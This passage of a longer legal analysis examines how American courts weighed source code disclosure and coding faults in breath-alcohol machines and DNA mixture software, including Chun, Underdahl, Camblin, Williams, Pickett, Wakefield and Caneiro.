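Both appeals courts counted earlier rulings in favour of the software as evidence of its acceptance. Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports that courts have admitted TrueAllele more than fifty times after a challenge, and that all nine appeals were decided in its favour. This count shows that judges have been persuaded, but it adds no information about the error rate. If each judge relies partly on earlier rulings, the fifty may rest on few independent reviews of the evidence.

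New Jersey's highest court dealt with this problem in a fingerprint case in June 2026. Someone had burgled a restaurant twice in 2018, and only fingerprints linked French Lee to the crimes. Before trial, his lawyer cited a 2009 National Academy of Sciences report and the 2016 PCAST report, which both questioned how consistently examiners reach the same conclusion. The lawyer also cited two studies of examiners' accuracy, discussed in the PCAST report, for false-match rates of 1 in 306 and 1 in 18, though PCAST still judged the method scientifically valid. The trial judge admitted the fingerprints without hearing any witnesses, noting that New Jersey courts had accepted such evidence for more than a century and that federal courts had found the method reliable.

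In *State v. French G. Lee* (2026), Chief Justice Rabner held for a unanimous court that the judge should have conducted a hearing. Neither side had cited a published New Jersey decision that examined fingerprint reliability in depth. The four federal appeals rulings the prosecutor cited all came before the PCAST report, so those courts could not have considered its error rates. Rabner repeated a principle from an earlier New Jersey case, that the reliability of an expert method "should not be frozen in time".

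In *Anderson*, Bove relied more on one of those four rulings, the Third Circuit's *United States v. Mitchell* (2004), than on any other precedent. He used it to accept operators' discretion, define the relevant scientific field narrowly and treat low estimated error rates as strong support. Doubts about fingerprint evidence do not apply directly to TrueAllele, because it has its own test results. But Bove's reliance on *Mitchell* shows how a court can keep citing a decision on reliability long after researchers have produced better data on the method that decision approved.

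The New Jersey Supreme Court (2026) recalled a retired appeals judge, Carmen Messano, to hear the scientific evidence on whether fingerprint evidence is reliable, which Rabner did not decide. Messano's term runs from September 1, 2026 to March 1, 2027 unless the court orders otherwise. Messano is to report on whether the evidence against Lee meets the state's current standard and, if it does, what limits should apply to it. If the court then finds the evidence unreliable, Lee's conviction cannot stand.

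## What source code reviews of breath-alcohol machines found

In *Anderson*, the Third Circuit admitted a TrueAllele result although the defence had not received the program's source code. But in drunk-driving cases in New Jersey, Minnesota and Massachusetts, experts for both sides read the code of a breath machine, and judges then had to decide which of the faults the experts found could change a driver's result.

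### From a breath to a blood-alcohol figure

Alcohol passes from the blood into the air deep in the lungs. A breath machine measures the alcohol in the breath and multiplies it by a fixed ratio to estimate the alcohol in the blood. The usual ratio is 2,100 to 1, which assumes that one millilitre of blood holds as much alcohol as 2,100 millilitres of deep-lung air. A machine that measures 0.08 grams of alcohol per 210 litres of breath therefore reports 0.08 grams per 100 millilitres of blood, or 0.08%, the legal limit for most American drivers. People's true ratios differ, so a reading of 0.080 means an actual level of about 0.072 for a driver whose ratio is 1,900 and about 0.088 for one whose ratio is 2,300.

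An infrared sensor shines light through a chamber full of breath. Alcohol absorbs certain wavelengths, so less light reaches the detector. If I₀ is the light that arrives through clean air, I the light that arrives through breath and L the length of the chamber, then I = I₀e^(−kcL), and the alcohol concentration is c = ln(I₀/I) / (kL). Technicians determine the constant k by running vapour with a known alcohol concentration through the machine. In a fuel cell, alcohol reacts on a catalyst and produces an electric current, and the area under the current-time curve is proportional to the amount of alcohol.

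The Intoxilyzer 5000EN, which CMI makes, uses infrared. The Alcotest 7110, from Draeger, uses both sensors. Justice Helen Hoens described how New Jersey's version of the Alcotest software gets from those signals to a printed report in the New Jersey Supreme Court's *State v. Jane H. Chun, et al* (2008):

- It runs vapour from a 0.10% solution through the machine before and after the driver's breaths, and stops the test if the first reading falls outside 0.095 to 0.105.
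- It accepts a breath only if the driver blows at least 1.5 litres over at least 4.5 seconds, at 2.5 litres a minute or more, and the infrared reading has levelled off, changing by no more than 1% in a quarter of a second.
- It takes two breaths, which give four readings. If these disagree by more than a set tolerance, it asks for a third breath.
- It reports the lowest acceptable reading and drops the third decimal place, so 0.089 becomes 0.08.

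Other states chose different rules for the same hardware. In Massachusetts, the Alcotest reports only the infrared reading and uses the fuel cell as a check. If a driver's infrared readings were all 0.081 and the fuel-cell readings all 0.079, New Jersey's software would print 0.07 and Massachusetts's 0.08.

### How New Jersey got the code

Twenty drivers in Middlesex County challenged the Alcotest, and in December 2005 the state's highest court took up their cases together. It appointed a retired appeals judge, Michael Patrick King, as special master to hear the evidence. In February 2006 he ordered the State to give the defence the machine's software, algorithms, electronic schematics and source code, according to *alcotest breath machine* (2008), a lawyer's repost of King's first report.

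Draeger was not a party to the case and refused to release the code on any terms, turning down King's offers of a protective order and a place in the proceedings. King concluded that he could count the refusal as evidence against the machine's reliability, and went ahead without the code. After four months of hearings, with eleven witnesses for the State and two experts for the defence, he found the Alcotest reliable if the State made certain changes. Draeger asked to join the case only after that finding, and the court sent the case back to King so that the defence could have the code examined.

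The court ordered the source code review because of the constitutional rights at stake, although Hoens admitted that there was a good argument against it. If a machine keeps measuring known samples correctly, how it does so may matter little.

The court first wanted one independent software firm to review the code and report within ninety days of receiving it. The two sides could not agree on a firm, so each hired its own. *Summary of the Software House Findings for the Source Code*, a defence account, says that Draeger hired SysTest and the drivers hired Base One. It reports that Base One counted 19,400 potential errors, while SysTest found no sign that the programmers had intended to produce invalid results. King heard ten more days of testimony and again found the machine reliable, with further conditions.

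### The faults in the Alcotest code

Both sides accepted only one coding error, a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more values into a block of memory than the block can hold. The Alcotest's block had space for four readings, enough for two breaths. A third breath makes six readings, and the extra values corrupted the fuel-cell reading from the second breath. If that reading was the lowest, the machine skipped it and reported the next lowest.

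Suppose a driver gives three breaths and the machine measures each one twice, with the infrared figure first: 0.110 and 0.111, 0.081 and 0.079, and 0.083 and 0.082. The first breath disagrees with the others, so the machine should use the second and third. The lowest of those four readings is 0.079, which it should report as 0.07. With the error, it would take 0.081 and report 0.08, wrongly putting the driver over the limit.

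Draeger's own expert, Bruce Geller, found the fault, and Draeger's programmer, Brian Shaffer, admitted having introduced it. The printed report still showed all six readings correctly, so the New Jersey Supreme Court did not throw out the affected tests. The court corrected the tolerance in a formula that Shaffer had supplied and required prosecutors to recalculate each test with it.

The drivers also objected to the way the machine averaged its infrared readings, which it took every quarter of a second. The software averaged the first two readings, then averaged that result with the third, and so on, so the last reading counted for half the total. For readings of 0.08, 0.09 and 0.10, this method gives 0.0925, while the ordinary average is 0.09. Over a full breath, the final second's four readings would make up about 94% of the result.

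Hoens agreed with the drivers that this was not a proper weighted average. She still approved it, because the last part of a breath comes from deepest in the lungs and best reflects the alcohol level in the blood. The rule requiring a levelled-off reading also limits the harm, because a breath whose readings jump from 0.09 to 0.10 in a quarter of a second would not pass. By the end of an acceptable breath the readings are nearly equal, so the exact weights make little difference.

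Near the end of his testimony, Shaffer revealed that the software adjusted for ageing fuel cells, which neither side's reviewers had noticed in the code. An old cell reacts more slowly, so the machine stops measuring before all the current has come through, and the reading is too low. When the check against a solution of known alcohol concentration suggested such drift, the software raised the driver's fuel-cell readings by up to a quarter of the gap between them and the infrared readings.

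Draeger had sold the Alcotest as having two completely independent sensors, but this adjustment made one partly depend on the other. That could matter near the 0.080 limit. If the fuel cell reads 0.079 and the infrared sensor reads 0.084, adding a quarter of the 0.005 gap raises the lower reading to just over 0.080. Hoens was confident that such a small correction could not lead to an innocent driver's conviction. She noted that the machine measured known solutions accurately and that fuel-cell readings were sometimes higher than infrared ones, which should not happen if the software were raising them to match. Her conclusion is reasonable if the infrared reading is right, but if that reading is too high, the adjustment moves the fuel-cell reading towards the error it is supposed to reveal.

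Someone had also switched off a feature that shut the machine down after a catastrophic error. Most of the experts thought such an error would freeze the machine, and the defence expert who suspected it might print a false result could not explain how. The court ordered Draeger to turn the feature back on but let past results stand. It treated the defence's other complaints, including that the code's style was outdated and that it followed no recognised design standard, as matters of style and theory, because nobody had linked them to a wrong result.

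### The doubled tolerance

The court excluded results outright because of a faulty rule, which the software had followed correctly. New Jersey had long required two breath readings to agree within 0.01. In an earlier case about the Alcotest, a trial judge misdescribed the machine's tolerance in a way that doubled it. Thomas Brettell, the head of the state police laboratory, knew the description was mathematically wrong. The State still had Draeger reprogram the machine to use the wider range, partly because critics had complained that it required a third breath too often. In the county with the new software, third breaths almost disappeared.

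The court restored the tighter range, which required all four readings to lie within 0.005 or 5% of their average, whichever was greater. Hoens gave an example with readings of 0.089, 0.080, 0.091 and 0.084. Their average is 0.086, so the permitted range is 0.081 to 0.091. The reading of 0.080 falls outside it, which makes the result inadmissible. Under the doubled tolerance, the range would have been 0.076 to 0.096, and the machine would have accepted all four readings and reported 0.08, enough for a conviction.

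King had wanted to change the tolerance only for future tests, and the State argued that the wider range had not affected any driver's rights. Hoens disagreed because some drivers had lost the chance to give a third breath sample that might have cleared them. No formula could supply the missing result, so the court barred the State from using two-breath results outside the tighter range to prove that a driver was over the limit.

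### What New Jersey required afterwards

The court held that the machine was generally reliable and attached conditions to its use. Some dealt with past results. For every pending case the State had to calculate whether the readings agreed, and the judge had to check the arithmetic and keep it in the record for any appeal. Other conditions looked ahead:

- Draeger had to fix the tolerance and the buffer overflow, and program the machine to print its software version on every report.
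- Only Draeger could alter the software. The State had to describe any proposed change specifically to the parties, the public and the state bar association.
- The report had to show the readings from the known solution as they stood before any adjustment for fuel-cell drift.
- The State had to recalibrate every machine twice a year instead of once, and put all results in a central database open to defendants, with other people's personal details removed.
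- Draeger had to offer defence lawyers and their experts training like that given to police operators, at a reasonable price.

Prosecutors also had to give the defence twelve documents in every case, covering the machine's calibration, the strength of the test solutions and the accuracy of the instruments that heat those solutions and measure their temperature. They had to enter three of these into evidence at trial: the latest calibration report, the latest report on a change of the test solution, and the laboratory certificate for the solution used in the driver's own test. The court considered the others "tests of tests" and left it to the defence to raise any problems with them. The police operator had to be available for cross-examination.

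The court refused to make Draeger follow any particular programming standard. It also did not appoint an independent firm to review later versions, leaving that question for a future challenge. A lawyer can tell from the printout which version produced a result, but that version may contain code that no outsider has read.

### Minnesota's two answers about one machine

In 2006 a Minnesota driver, Dale Underdahl, asked for the source code of the Intoxilyzer 5000EN. The State said the code belonged to CMI, but the State's contract for the machines included a term giving defence lawyers access. In 2007 the state's highest court declined to block an order to produce the code.

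Criminal cases against Underdahl and Timothy Brunner reached the same court in 2009. The trial judges had ordered the State to produce the code within thirty days or lose certain charges and the breath results, as Justice Meyer recounted in *State v. Underdahl*. The court required a defendant to show that the code might relate to guilt or innocence. Brunner met that requirement with the help of written testimony from David Wagner, a Berkeley computer scientist. According to the Legal Examiner, a law-firm blog, Wagner explained how source code had helped people find defects in voting machines. Underdahl had offered no such support, so the court reversed the order in his case.

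Judges across Minnesota granted more than 4,200 such requests, and in January 2010 the state's Supreme Court assigned the disputes to one trial judge, Jerome Abrams. The Supreme Court's *In Re Source Code Evidentiary Hearings* (2012) mainly concerns the hearing he held that December.

The most damaging evidence against the drivers came from Computer Forensic Services, the firm they had hired to review the code. Its team went through the code line by line and concluded that the machine gave valid measurements and worked as designed. Abrams said that this report cast "a large shadow over the hearing". Karl Schubert, who had worked on the review, then testified for the drivers that a result near 0.08 was unreliable unless it came with its margin of error, which he put at 10%. With that margin, a reading of 0.080 could mean anything from 0.072 to 0.088. The State called a vice president of Computer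 Forensic Services, who disagreed with him. Abrams ruled that whether to report a margin of error was a policy question outside the dispute over code.

Another defence expert, Timothy Black, had travelled to Kentucky and spent six and a half hours with the code, which runs to more than 1,100 printed pages. He found that the self-tests would miss an unplugged heater and that the machine did not detect radio signals at mobile-phone frequencies. Abrams thought little of his experiments, which Black had barely documented. The State's expert, Stephen Nuspl, replied that operators could spot a malfunction and keep phones away from the machine.

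The complaint that succeeded was that the Intoxilyzer could call an adequate breath "deficient". The machine needed at least 1.1 litres of air to accept a breath, but in version 240 of the software, a built-in safeguard raised this to about 1.8 litres if the driver blew very hard. Minnesota law treats a failure to give two adequate breaths as refusing the test. Employees of the state crime laboratory had been asking CMI since 2006 whether it had changed the acceptance rules, and had run their own tests. With a record of what each software update changed, they could have found out without a lawsuit.

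Abrams admitted the numerical results because the volume fault affected whether the machine accepted a breath, not the alcohol measurement. He excluded reports of a deficient sample from version 240 unless other evidence, such as an officer's testimony that the driver had not blown unusually hard, showed that the software was not to blame. The Minnesota Supreme Court affirmed both rulings in June 2012, finding that the State had shown the numerical results to be reliable under the more-likely-than-not standard. Denning wrote in *Breath Tests* (2013) that "The State mostly won". *Minn. court says Intoxilyzer is reliable* (MPR News, 2012) reports that the decision sent more than 4,000 cases back to the trial courts.

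Three justices dissented, objecting mainly to a further ruling that barred drivers with a numerical result from raising the same code faults before their own juries. The majority replied that the faults were irrelevant once a judge had found that they did not affect the number, and that Abrams would hear new challenges based on new evidence. The ruling avoided thousands of repeat hearings. But a driver tested with a phone beside the machine may want the jury to know both that phones can disturb it and that the software cannot detect them. Under the ruling, an expert can tell the jury only the first point.

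### Massachusetts asks for a hearing

Kirk Camblin's breath test in April 2008 read 0.16, twice the legal limit. Draeger disclosed the Alcotest's source code to his experts under a nondisclosure agreement, and he and sixty-one other defendants asked a judge to exclude their results. The judge refused without a hearing, reasoning that a statute made infrared breath tests admissible and that the New Jersey ruling had already dealt with the alleged defects.

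In *Commonwealth v. Camblin* (2015), the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court held that this was a mistake. The legislature could declare breath tests admissible in general, but defendants could still challenge the reliability of a new kind of machine. The court also could not tell from the written reports alone that the defence's criticisms had no merit.

Those reports show why a count of errors is not very informative. Joel Cohen, a software engineer working for the defence, had run the code through LINT, a program that scans for suspicious constructions, and it flagged more than 7,000 errors and 3,000 warnings. Daniel Hestad, the prosecution's analyst, answered that such scanners raise many false alarms and that a real error may be in code that cannot affect a result. He agreed that one group of errors, uninitialised variables, was unsafe practice. A program reads these variables before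 giving them a value, so they may contain whatever was left in memory. Hestad said that none of them was in the parts of the code that bear directly on the alcohol measurement. Another expert with the code can check that claim, which makes it far more useful than the total number of errors.

After the hearing, a trial judge found only "minor flaws in the source code" and put the chance that they would produce a falsely high result at about one in a million. By the time the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court upheld the decision in *Commonwealth v. Camblin* (2017), Camblin's lawyers had switched to arguing that the machine could register other substances in the breath as alcohol.

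Reading the code could not settle whether the machine might mistake other substances for alcohol. Acetone, which the body produces naturally in people who have diabetes or are dieting, absorbs infrared light much like alcohol at the wavelength older machines used. Draeger's witness, Hansueli Ryser, testified that the Alcotest's wavelength avoided this overlap and that its fuel cell would reveal most other substances. Donald Barry, an astronomer testifying for the defence, objected that the agencies that certified the machine had not tested it on mixtures of alcohol and interfering substances. The judge relied on those agencies' standard tests, and the appeals court found that he was entitled to. Barry's objection still has some merit, because a driver's breath could well contain both.

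### Why other courts refused disclosure

Many defendants never got access to the source code. In *Moe v. State* (2006), a Florida appeals court refused to make prosecutors produce breath-machine code that only the manufacturer had. The duty to disclose binds the government and not the company, so access depends heavily on the contract under which a state buys its machines. Minnesota had bargained for access and other states had not, so drivers tested on similar machines had different chances of seeing the code.

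In *Commonwealth v. House* (2009), Kentucky's highest court upheld an order cancelling a subpoena to the manufacturer, CMI. The driver had offered nothing to suggest a fault in the code, and the court regarded the request as a fishing expedition.

It is hard for defendants to specify an error in code they haven't seen, but judges also worry about the cost of thousands of speculative requests in routine cases. Minnesota's 4,200 orders suggest that this worry is realistic. Brunner's request shows a sensible middle course, since he relied on what experts had learned from comparable machines. A defendant could also point to an unexplained result or an undocumented software change. Requiring proof of an actual error would be too strict, because the New Jersey overflow was discovered only after the court had ordered the review.

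Manufacturers' claims of secrecy have proved weaker. Base One reported that the Alcotest code consisted mostly of general algorithms and was "not really unique or proprietary", according to Slashdot's *Breathalyzer Source Code Revealed*. The defence had hired Base One, but Draeger did eventually disclose the code under protective terms in two states. In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the New Jersey Appellate Division cited *Chun* as precedent when it ordered access to the code of DNA software.

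### What reading code can establish

Code review is most useful for finding rules that go wrong only in rare conditions. Police technicians could have tested the Alcotest for years with solutions of known alcohol concentration without noticing the buffer overflow, because a calibration check never involves three disagreeing breaths. Perhaps 5% of drivers would ordinarily need a third breath. If each of the six readings were equally likely to be the lowest, the error would affect fewer than one test in a hundred, and it would change the reported figure in only some of those. It would barely change the average error rate, but it could decide the case of a driver at the legal limit.

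Even a paid team of reviewers can miss something important. Shaffer's testimony revealed more about the drift adjustment than either firm's report had. Reviewing code is also a poor way to judge whether what it does is sensible. A reviewer comparing New Jersey's program with its specification would have found that the State had asked for the doubled tolerance, and the program would have passed verification.

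A reviewer also cannot learn from code how accurate the machine is on real breath, because that depends on the driver's own ratio of blood alcohol to breath alcohol, how the person breathes, and what else is in the sample. Abrams noted a study by the forensic scientist Rod Gullberg in which differences in the people tested were the largest source of variation in the results. Only measurements on people, ideally with blood samples for comparison, can show how large those errors are. Code can also pass review even if technicians have not maintained a particular machine. In later Massachusetts litigation over the Alcotest's successor, the serious problems were calibration failures and records that the state laboratory had withheld.

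## The dispute over DNA software's source code

Nobody knows the true likelihood ratio for a DNA mixture, so a laboratory cannot check mixture software the way it can check a breath machine against a blood sample. Defence lawyers argue that experts therefore need to read the software's source code. Developers and prosecutors answer that tests on known samples are enough. Both sides often cite a program that New York City no longer uses.

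### New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool

Employees of New York City's crime laboratory, part of the Office of Chief Medical Examiner, invented the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), and outside consultants programmed it. According to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*, the laboratory used it in about 1,350 cases over five and a half years, starting in 2011. About fifty other jurisdictions sent samples to the laboratory. When defence lawyers asked for the code, the laboratory said it was proprietary.

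Eugene Lien, a technical leader at the laboratory, wrote in a 2017 affidavit that soon after casework began, he and his colleagues found a problem in FST's mathematics that could skew results. They took the program offline, had parts of it re-coded, ran what Lien called a performance check and resumed casework in July 2011. They did not repeat the full validation study or tell the state's oversight commission about the change.

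An outside expert first read FST's source code in the federal gun case against Kevin Johnson. Police had found two guns in an apartment where Johnson was staying, and FST gave a likelihood ratio of 156 for his DNA on one gun and 66 million on the other. In July 2016 Judge Valerie Caproni ruled that the code was relevant at least to a Daubert hearing, as the ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code* reports. She gave the defence access to it, but a protective order barred the defence's lawyers and experts from discussing or sharing the code.

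Nathan Adams, a systems engineer at a forensic consulting firm in Ohio, read FST's source code for Johnson and found a function that discarded data in some circumstances. The laboratory had not described this step in its testimony, publications or conference talks, according to *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System*. The New Jersey Appellate Division, which later relied heavily on the episode, wrote that FST dropped a marker from the calculation, without notifying the user, when a sum of allele frequencies exceeded 0.97.

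The effect of leaving out the marker depends on the suspect. If the sum covers the alleles seen in the sample, a total above 0.97 means that the sample contains nearly every allele people have at that marker. Most suspects would fit, so the marker usually adds little. A suspect with one of the rare missing alleles would not fit, and the marker would be evidence in that person's favour. If the ratio at that marker was 0.1, leaving it out would make the overall ratio ten times too high. For a suspect who does fit, the omission could lower the overall ratio a little. The larger errors would therefore probably hurt people who did not leave the DNA.

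The laboratory called Adams's criticisms cosmetic and kept defending FST's results. It had already replaced the program at the beginning of 2017. In October 2017, Caproni lifted the protective order at ProPublica's request, which the laboratory did not oppose, and ProPublica published the code.

A group of defence lawyers suspected that the 2011 re-coding had introduced the discarding step. If they were right, the laboratory's validation study tested a version without that step, and a good result would be little help in judging the version that analysts used on evidence.

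### What Williams decided

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, considered FST in a murder case from the Bronx. The laboratory had used FST and a technique that copies very small DNA samples more times than usual to link Cadman Williams to a gun. The trial judge admitted both results without a Frye hearing, relying largely on other trial judges who had done the same.

Fahey (2020), writing for the court in *People v Williams*, held that the judge should have conducted a Frye hearing on FST. The laboratory was the program's only developer and only user, which Fahey called "an invitation to bias". He accepted a state panel of DNA scientists' approval of FST as relevant evidence, but said it could not replace scrutiny by scientists with no professional stake in the program. He also excused the defence for offering little outside criticism, since outsiders had never had access to the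 software. The court still upheld the conviction, finding the error harmless because of a video of the shooting and evidence from an eyewitness and Williams's former girlfriend.

*The New York Court of Appeals Returns* (2022), a post on a forensic science and law blog, points out that the court in *Williams* did not hold FST's output inadmissible, though later arguments sometimes treat the decision as a finding against the program itself. Fahey assessed the trial judge's 2014 and 2015 rulings by the science of that time, when Adams had not yet read the code.

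Chief Judge Janet DiFiore agreed that the judge should have held a hearing, but thought the majority was unfair to the laboratory, which had followed national guidelines and obtained the state's approval. She was more concerned about the sample. One swab from the gun yielded 17.2 picograms of DNA, while the prosecution's papers suggested that the laboratory had validated its methods only down to 25 picograms. She also noted that FST's first report in the case came in July 2011. The laboratory resumed casework with the re-coded program that same month.

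### How serious the STRmix errors were

STRmix's developers publish a list of the coding faults they know about, which they call miscodes. The best-known one became public in Queensland, Australia, in 2015, after nearly three years in the program. Two computer scientists, Mats Heimdahl and Jeanna Matthews, told the New Jersey Appellate Division that it had affected sixty criminal cases, twenty-four of which needed new likelihood ratios. They counted at least thirteen coding faults in all.

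The court wrote that STRmix had "produced false results in sixty cases", but according to the newspaper article it cited, the ratios in the original and corrected statements appeared to be the same. The court gave no before-and-after figures for any of the sixty cases. In a later New Jersey case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro*, Lemieux (2025) wrote that cross-examination had shown that Heimdahl's account of the recalculated ratios, which came from newspaper reports, was inaccurate.

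John Buckleton, a New Zealand forensic scientist who helped create STRmix, testified in *Caneiro* that the faults found so far were minor. He said that many were in peripheral functions that did not affect the likelihood ratio, and that he knew of no criminal proceeding the faults had affected. The evidence suggests that the effects were small, but much of it comes from the developer.

### Pickett and the terms of inspection

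In April 2017 two men fired into a crowd in Jersey City, killing one person and wounding a ten-year-old girl. Police arrested Corey Pickett nearby and recovered a revolver and a ski mask along his route. Conventional DNA analysis connected him to the mask but could not use the sample from the revolver. Cybergenetics ran the data through its TrueAllele software and identified him as a source of DNA on both. The company's founder, Mark Perlin, testified for two days at a Frye hearing, and the defence asked for the source code before cross-examining him.

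Cybergenetics offered to let a defence expert inspect the code on these terms:

- The company would choose the time and place, supervise the expert and record everything on video.
- The expert would use an isolated computer, take notes only by hand and give them to the company afterwards.
- Nobody with a commercial, research or employment interest in a competing program could take part.
- A breach would bring an automatic penalty of $1,000,000.

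The ban on research interests could exclude academics who study rival programs, even though they are among the people best able to understand the code. Adams, whom Pickett's lawyers had also hired, objected that he could not compile or run the program. He also could not email the biologists and statisticians whose help he would need.

The company and the prosecutors later agreed to let the expert keep the notes and work at the prosecutor's office. But they still insisted on handwritten notes, supervision and the million-dollar penalty, even for a negligent breach. They also wanted the defence to carry $3,000,000 in liability insurance and accept the jurisdiction of Pennsylvania's courts. The defence proposed an order that would let its expert copy short passages and take screenshots, with the usual court sanctions for violations.

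Perlin also argued that reading the code was impractical. TrueAllele has about 170,000 lines of code, written in the mathematical programming language MATLAB, and he estimated that a person could read ten lines an hour. At that rate, reading all of it would take 17,000 hours, or eight and a half years of full-time work. The Appellate Division used this estimate against him, reasoning that an expert taking handwritten notes under supervision could not meaningfully examine code that dense.

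In February 2021 the court ordered disclosure. A defendant facing novel DNA software may see its source code under a protective order after showing a particularised need for it. Judges must consider:

1. whether there is a rational basis for ordering disclosure, including how far expert testimony supports the request;
2. how specific the request is;
3. what means exist to protect the company's intellectual property, such as a protective order;
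4. any other relevant factors unique to the case.

The order also covered records of testing, design, program requirements, bug reports and changes. For the terms of access, the court pointed to a model order that a federal court in California publishes for patent cases. The model order lets experts print parts of an opponent's code and sets no automatic financial penalty.

The prosecution had a strong reply on the first factor, because the FBI-sponsored working group's guidelines call for testing and do not require a code review. The court answered that none of TrueAllele's thirty-six validation studies had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a technology policy group, added that all of those studies predated the version used on Pickett's samples. Eighteen courts had refused to order independent review of the code, but the Appellate Division thought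 many of them had copied an early Pennsylvania ruling without examining it, and called the result a "house of cards".

The court sent the case back with instructions to compel disclosure and then finish the Frye hearing. In March 2021, The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* reported that Cybergenetics had at first limited reviewers of TrueAllele to pen and paper. The reviewers had since won an electronic copy that they could run and test themselves. Two years later, New Jersey replaced Frye in criminal cases with a test close to Daubert, and the state's next large dispute over DNA code took place under that test.

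### Why New York and the federal courts did not order disclosure

New York's Court of Appeals considered TrueAllele a year after *Pickett* and reached the opposite result. John Wakefield had been convicted of strangling a man with a guitar amplifier cord in 2010. The state police laboratory could conclude little from the mixed DNA. For the back of the victim's shirt collar, it calculated that about one unrelated person in 1,088 could have contributed. TrueAllele used the same data, including small peaks the laboratory had ignored, and produced a likelihood ratio of 170 quintillion.

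DiFiore (2022), in *People v Wakefield*, held that the trial judge had properly admitted the result without the code. The Frye test required scientists to accept the method, and about twenty-five validation studies and the state's own approval showed that they did. In her view, Wakefield's request for the code concerned the separate question of whether the program performed accurately and as intended. She accepted that Perlin's part in most of the studies was a legitimate concern, but four came from independent laboratories, and the defence had called no expert at the hearing.

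DiFiore also rejected the argument by Wakefield's lawyers that the source code was his real accuser and that he had a right to confront it. She replied that code cannot be cross-examined. TrueAllele's report did count as testimony against him, but Perlin, who understood its methods and parameters, had answered questions about it at trial.

*Wakefield* and *Pickett* conflict less than their results suggest. Both courts looked for a particularised need for the source code. Pickett's lawyers made a detailed motion, supported by twenty-four pages from Adams. Wakefield's lawyers included the code in a discovery demand but, after prosecutors said they did not have it, filed no motion showing why the defence needed it. Their request did have some support from a former member of the state's DNA panel, who stated that nobody could meaningfully validate TrueAllele without the code.

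The courts disagree about what general acceptance must cover. DiFiore asked whether forensic scientists accepted the method. The New Jersey judges also asked whether computer scientists would accept the program. Judge Jenny Rivera, who agreed only with the result in *Wakefield*, thought the trial judge could not find general acceptance while outsiders had no access to the code, but she would have upheld the conviction because the other evidence was overwhelming. She also noted that TrueAllele had gone through twenty-five versions since 1999 and that, according to Perlin, the company "made no effort to preserve" the earlier ones. A later reviewer may therefore be unable to run the version that produced an old result.

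In July 2025, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states left the source code dispute unresolved in *United States v. Brandon Chavis* (Benjamin, 2025), also known as *United States v. Beasley*. Brandon Chavis and Melissa Beasley were appealing their convictions for a series of armed robberies in and around Norfolk. Police had collected liquid from a puddle near one of the shops, and TrueAllele calculated that its match with Chavis was 33 trillion times more likely than a chance match with an unrelated African American. Chavis argued that the result was unreliable because the state's analyst had never examined the source code. The court declined to decide the point because his lawyer had not raised it at the reliability hearing or at trial. The analyst had admitted on cross-examination that she had not seen the code, but the lawyer did not follow up. The decision therefore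 does not establish that a court can do without source code.

In 2026, the Third Circuit held in *Anderson* that the chance to run TrueAllele was enough to make the method testable. McConnell (2026), writing on a blog about drug and medical-device litigation, thought the opinion mostly sound but had reservations about the refusal to give the defence the source code.

### Caneiro and independent verification

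After the defence in a New Jersey case won access to the code, the parties argued over how the developers had built and checked the program. Prosecutors charged Paul Caneiro with murdering four members of one family in November 2018. A private laboratory, Bode Technology, analysed thirteen items with STRmix version 2.5.11, and the state police later analysed two samples with version 2.8.0. The trial judge authorised code reviews of both versions under protective orders. After twelve days of testimony and argument, Judge Marc Lemieux admitted the results in a 212-page ruling on March 6, 2025.

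The defence relied on independent verification and validation, in which people separate from the developer carry out both kinds of check. IEEE 1012, a standard from an international engineers' association, describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means the reviewers did not write the code. Managerial independence means they answer to different managers, and financial independence means an outside organisation controls their budget. The standard also has four integrity levels, which rise with the harm a failure could cause. Adams put STRmix at level four because a false result could help convict an innocent person.

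Caneiro's lawyers argued that software with such consequences is a safety-critical system, like an aircraft control program, and that STRmix was unreliable because nobody had put it through the full procedure. Heimdahl testified that the developers had written the requirements document after the program, so it described what STRmix did instead of what it had to do. Another defence expert, Paul Martin, saw no sign that anyone had tested version 2.5.11's components separately before testing them together. Adams said that STRmix came closer to the standard than any other DNA program, but he did not accept partial compliance. The lawyers added that a code review during a criminal case could not replace the full procedure.

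Buckleton replied for the State that the standard was voluntary. Since version 2.3, an outside company had written the code and two teams at his government institute had tested it. The testers did the calculations separately and consulted the programmers only when they found a discrepancy they could not resolve. He argued that the developers were financially independent because they were civil servants on fixed salaries. But by his own description, financial independence requires a separate organisation to control the testing budget, and his institute both tested STRmix and sold it. He testified that the institute's Australian partner received a tenth of licence sales, about $1 million a year, which implies total sales of about $10 million a year.

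Lemieux did not require compliance with IEEE 1012. No regulator had classified DNA software as safety-critical, and Martin agreed the standard was not mandatory for it. Lemieux also thought the harm was less immediate than in a brake failure, because an expert explains STRmix's result in court, the defence cross-examines that expert and the jury weighs the result. Instead of IEEE 1012, he relied on practices that forensic DNA scientists had adapted from software engineering. Under these practices, developers should disclose the method so that others can reproduce it outside the program, make their validation data available, test and document every version, and report bugs and fixes.

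His distinction between process and result is reasonable, because a badly documented program can still calculate correctly, and none of the defence experts showed him a wrong likelihood ratio. His faith in the trial as a safeguard is less convincing. Cross-examination can expose an analyst's bad choice, but an analyst who has never seen the code can't say much about a fault in it, as the Virginia analyst's testimony showed.

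Lemieux also criticised the defence experts for stopping too soon. Adams spent three days with version 2.5.11 in November 2022 and could not build a working copy, partly because he lacked a licence file. He therefore could not confirm that the code on the screen had produced the results in the case. He said he had raised the problem with the institute's lawyers, but they disputed this, and Lemieux concluded that he had not asked for help. Martin also had trouble, with version 2.8.0, but contacted the institute and got the problem fixed.

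Adams suggested that he had seen serious flaws in earlier reviews of STRmix, but said that confidentiality agreements and protective orders kept him from describing them. Lemieux gave Adams's opinions minimal weight. A judge has little basis for accepting that a flaw exists if nobody describes it. But if Adams was right about the restrictions, an expert who finds a flaw in one case can't report it in the next, and each new defendant has to pay someone to find it again. Adams's FST review became widely useful only after Caproni lifted her protective order.

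Lemieux's ruling is an unpublished trial-court decision, so other judges do not have to follow it. It is still one of the most detailed examinations of DNA software engineering by an American court.

### Whether reading or testing found the errors

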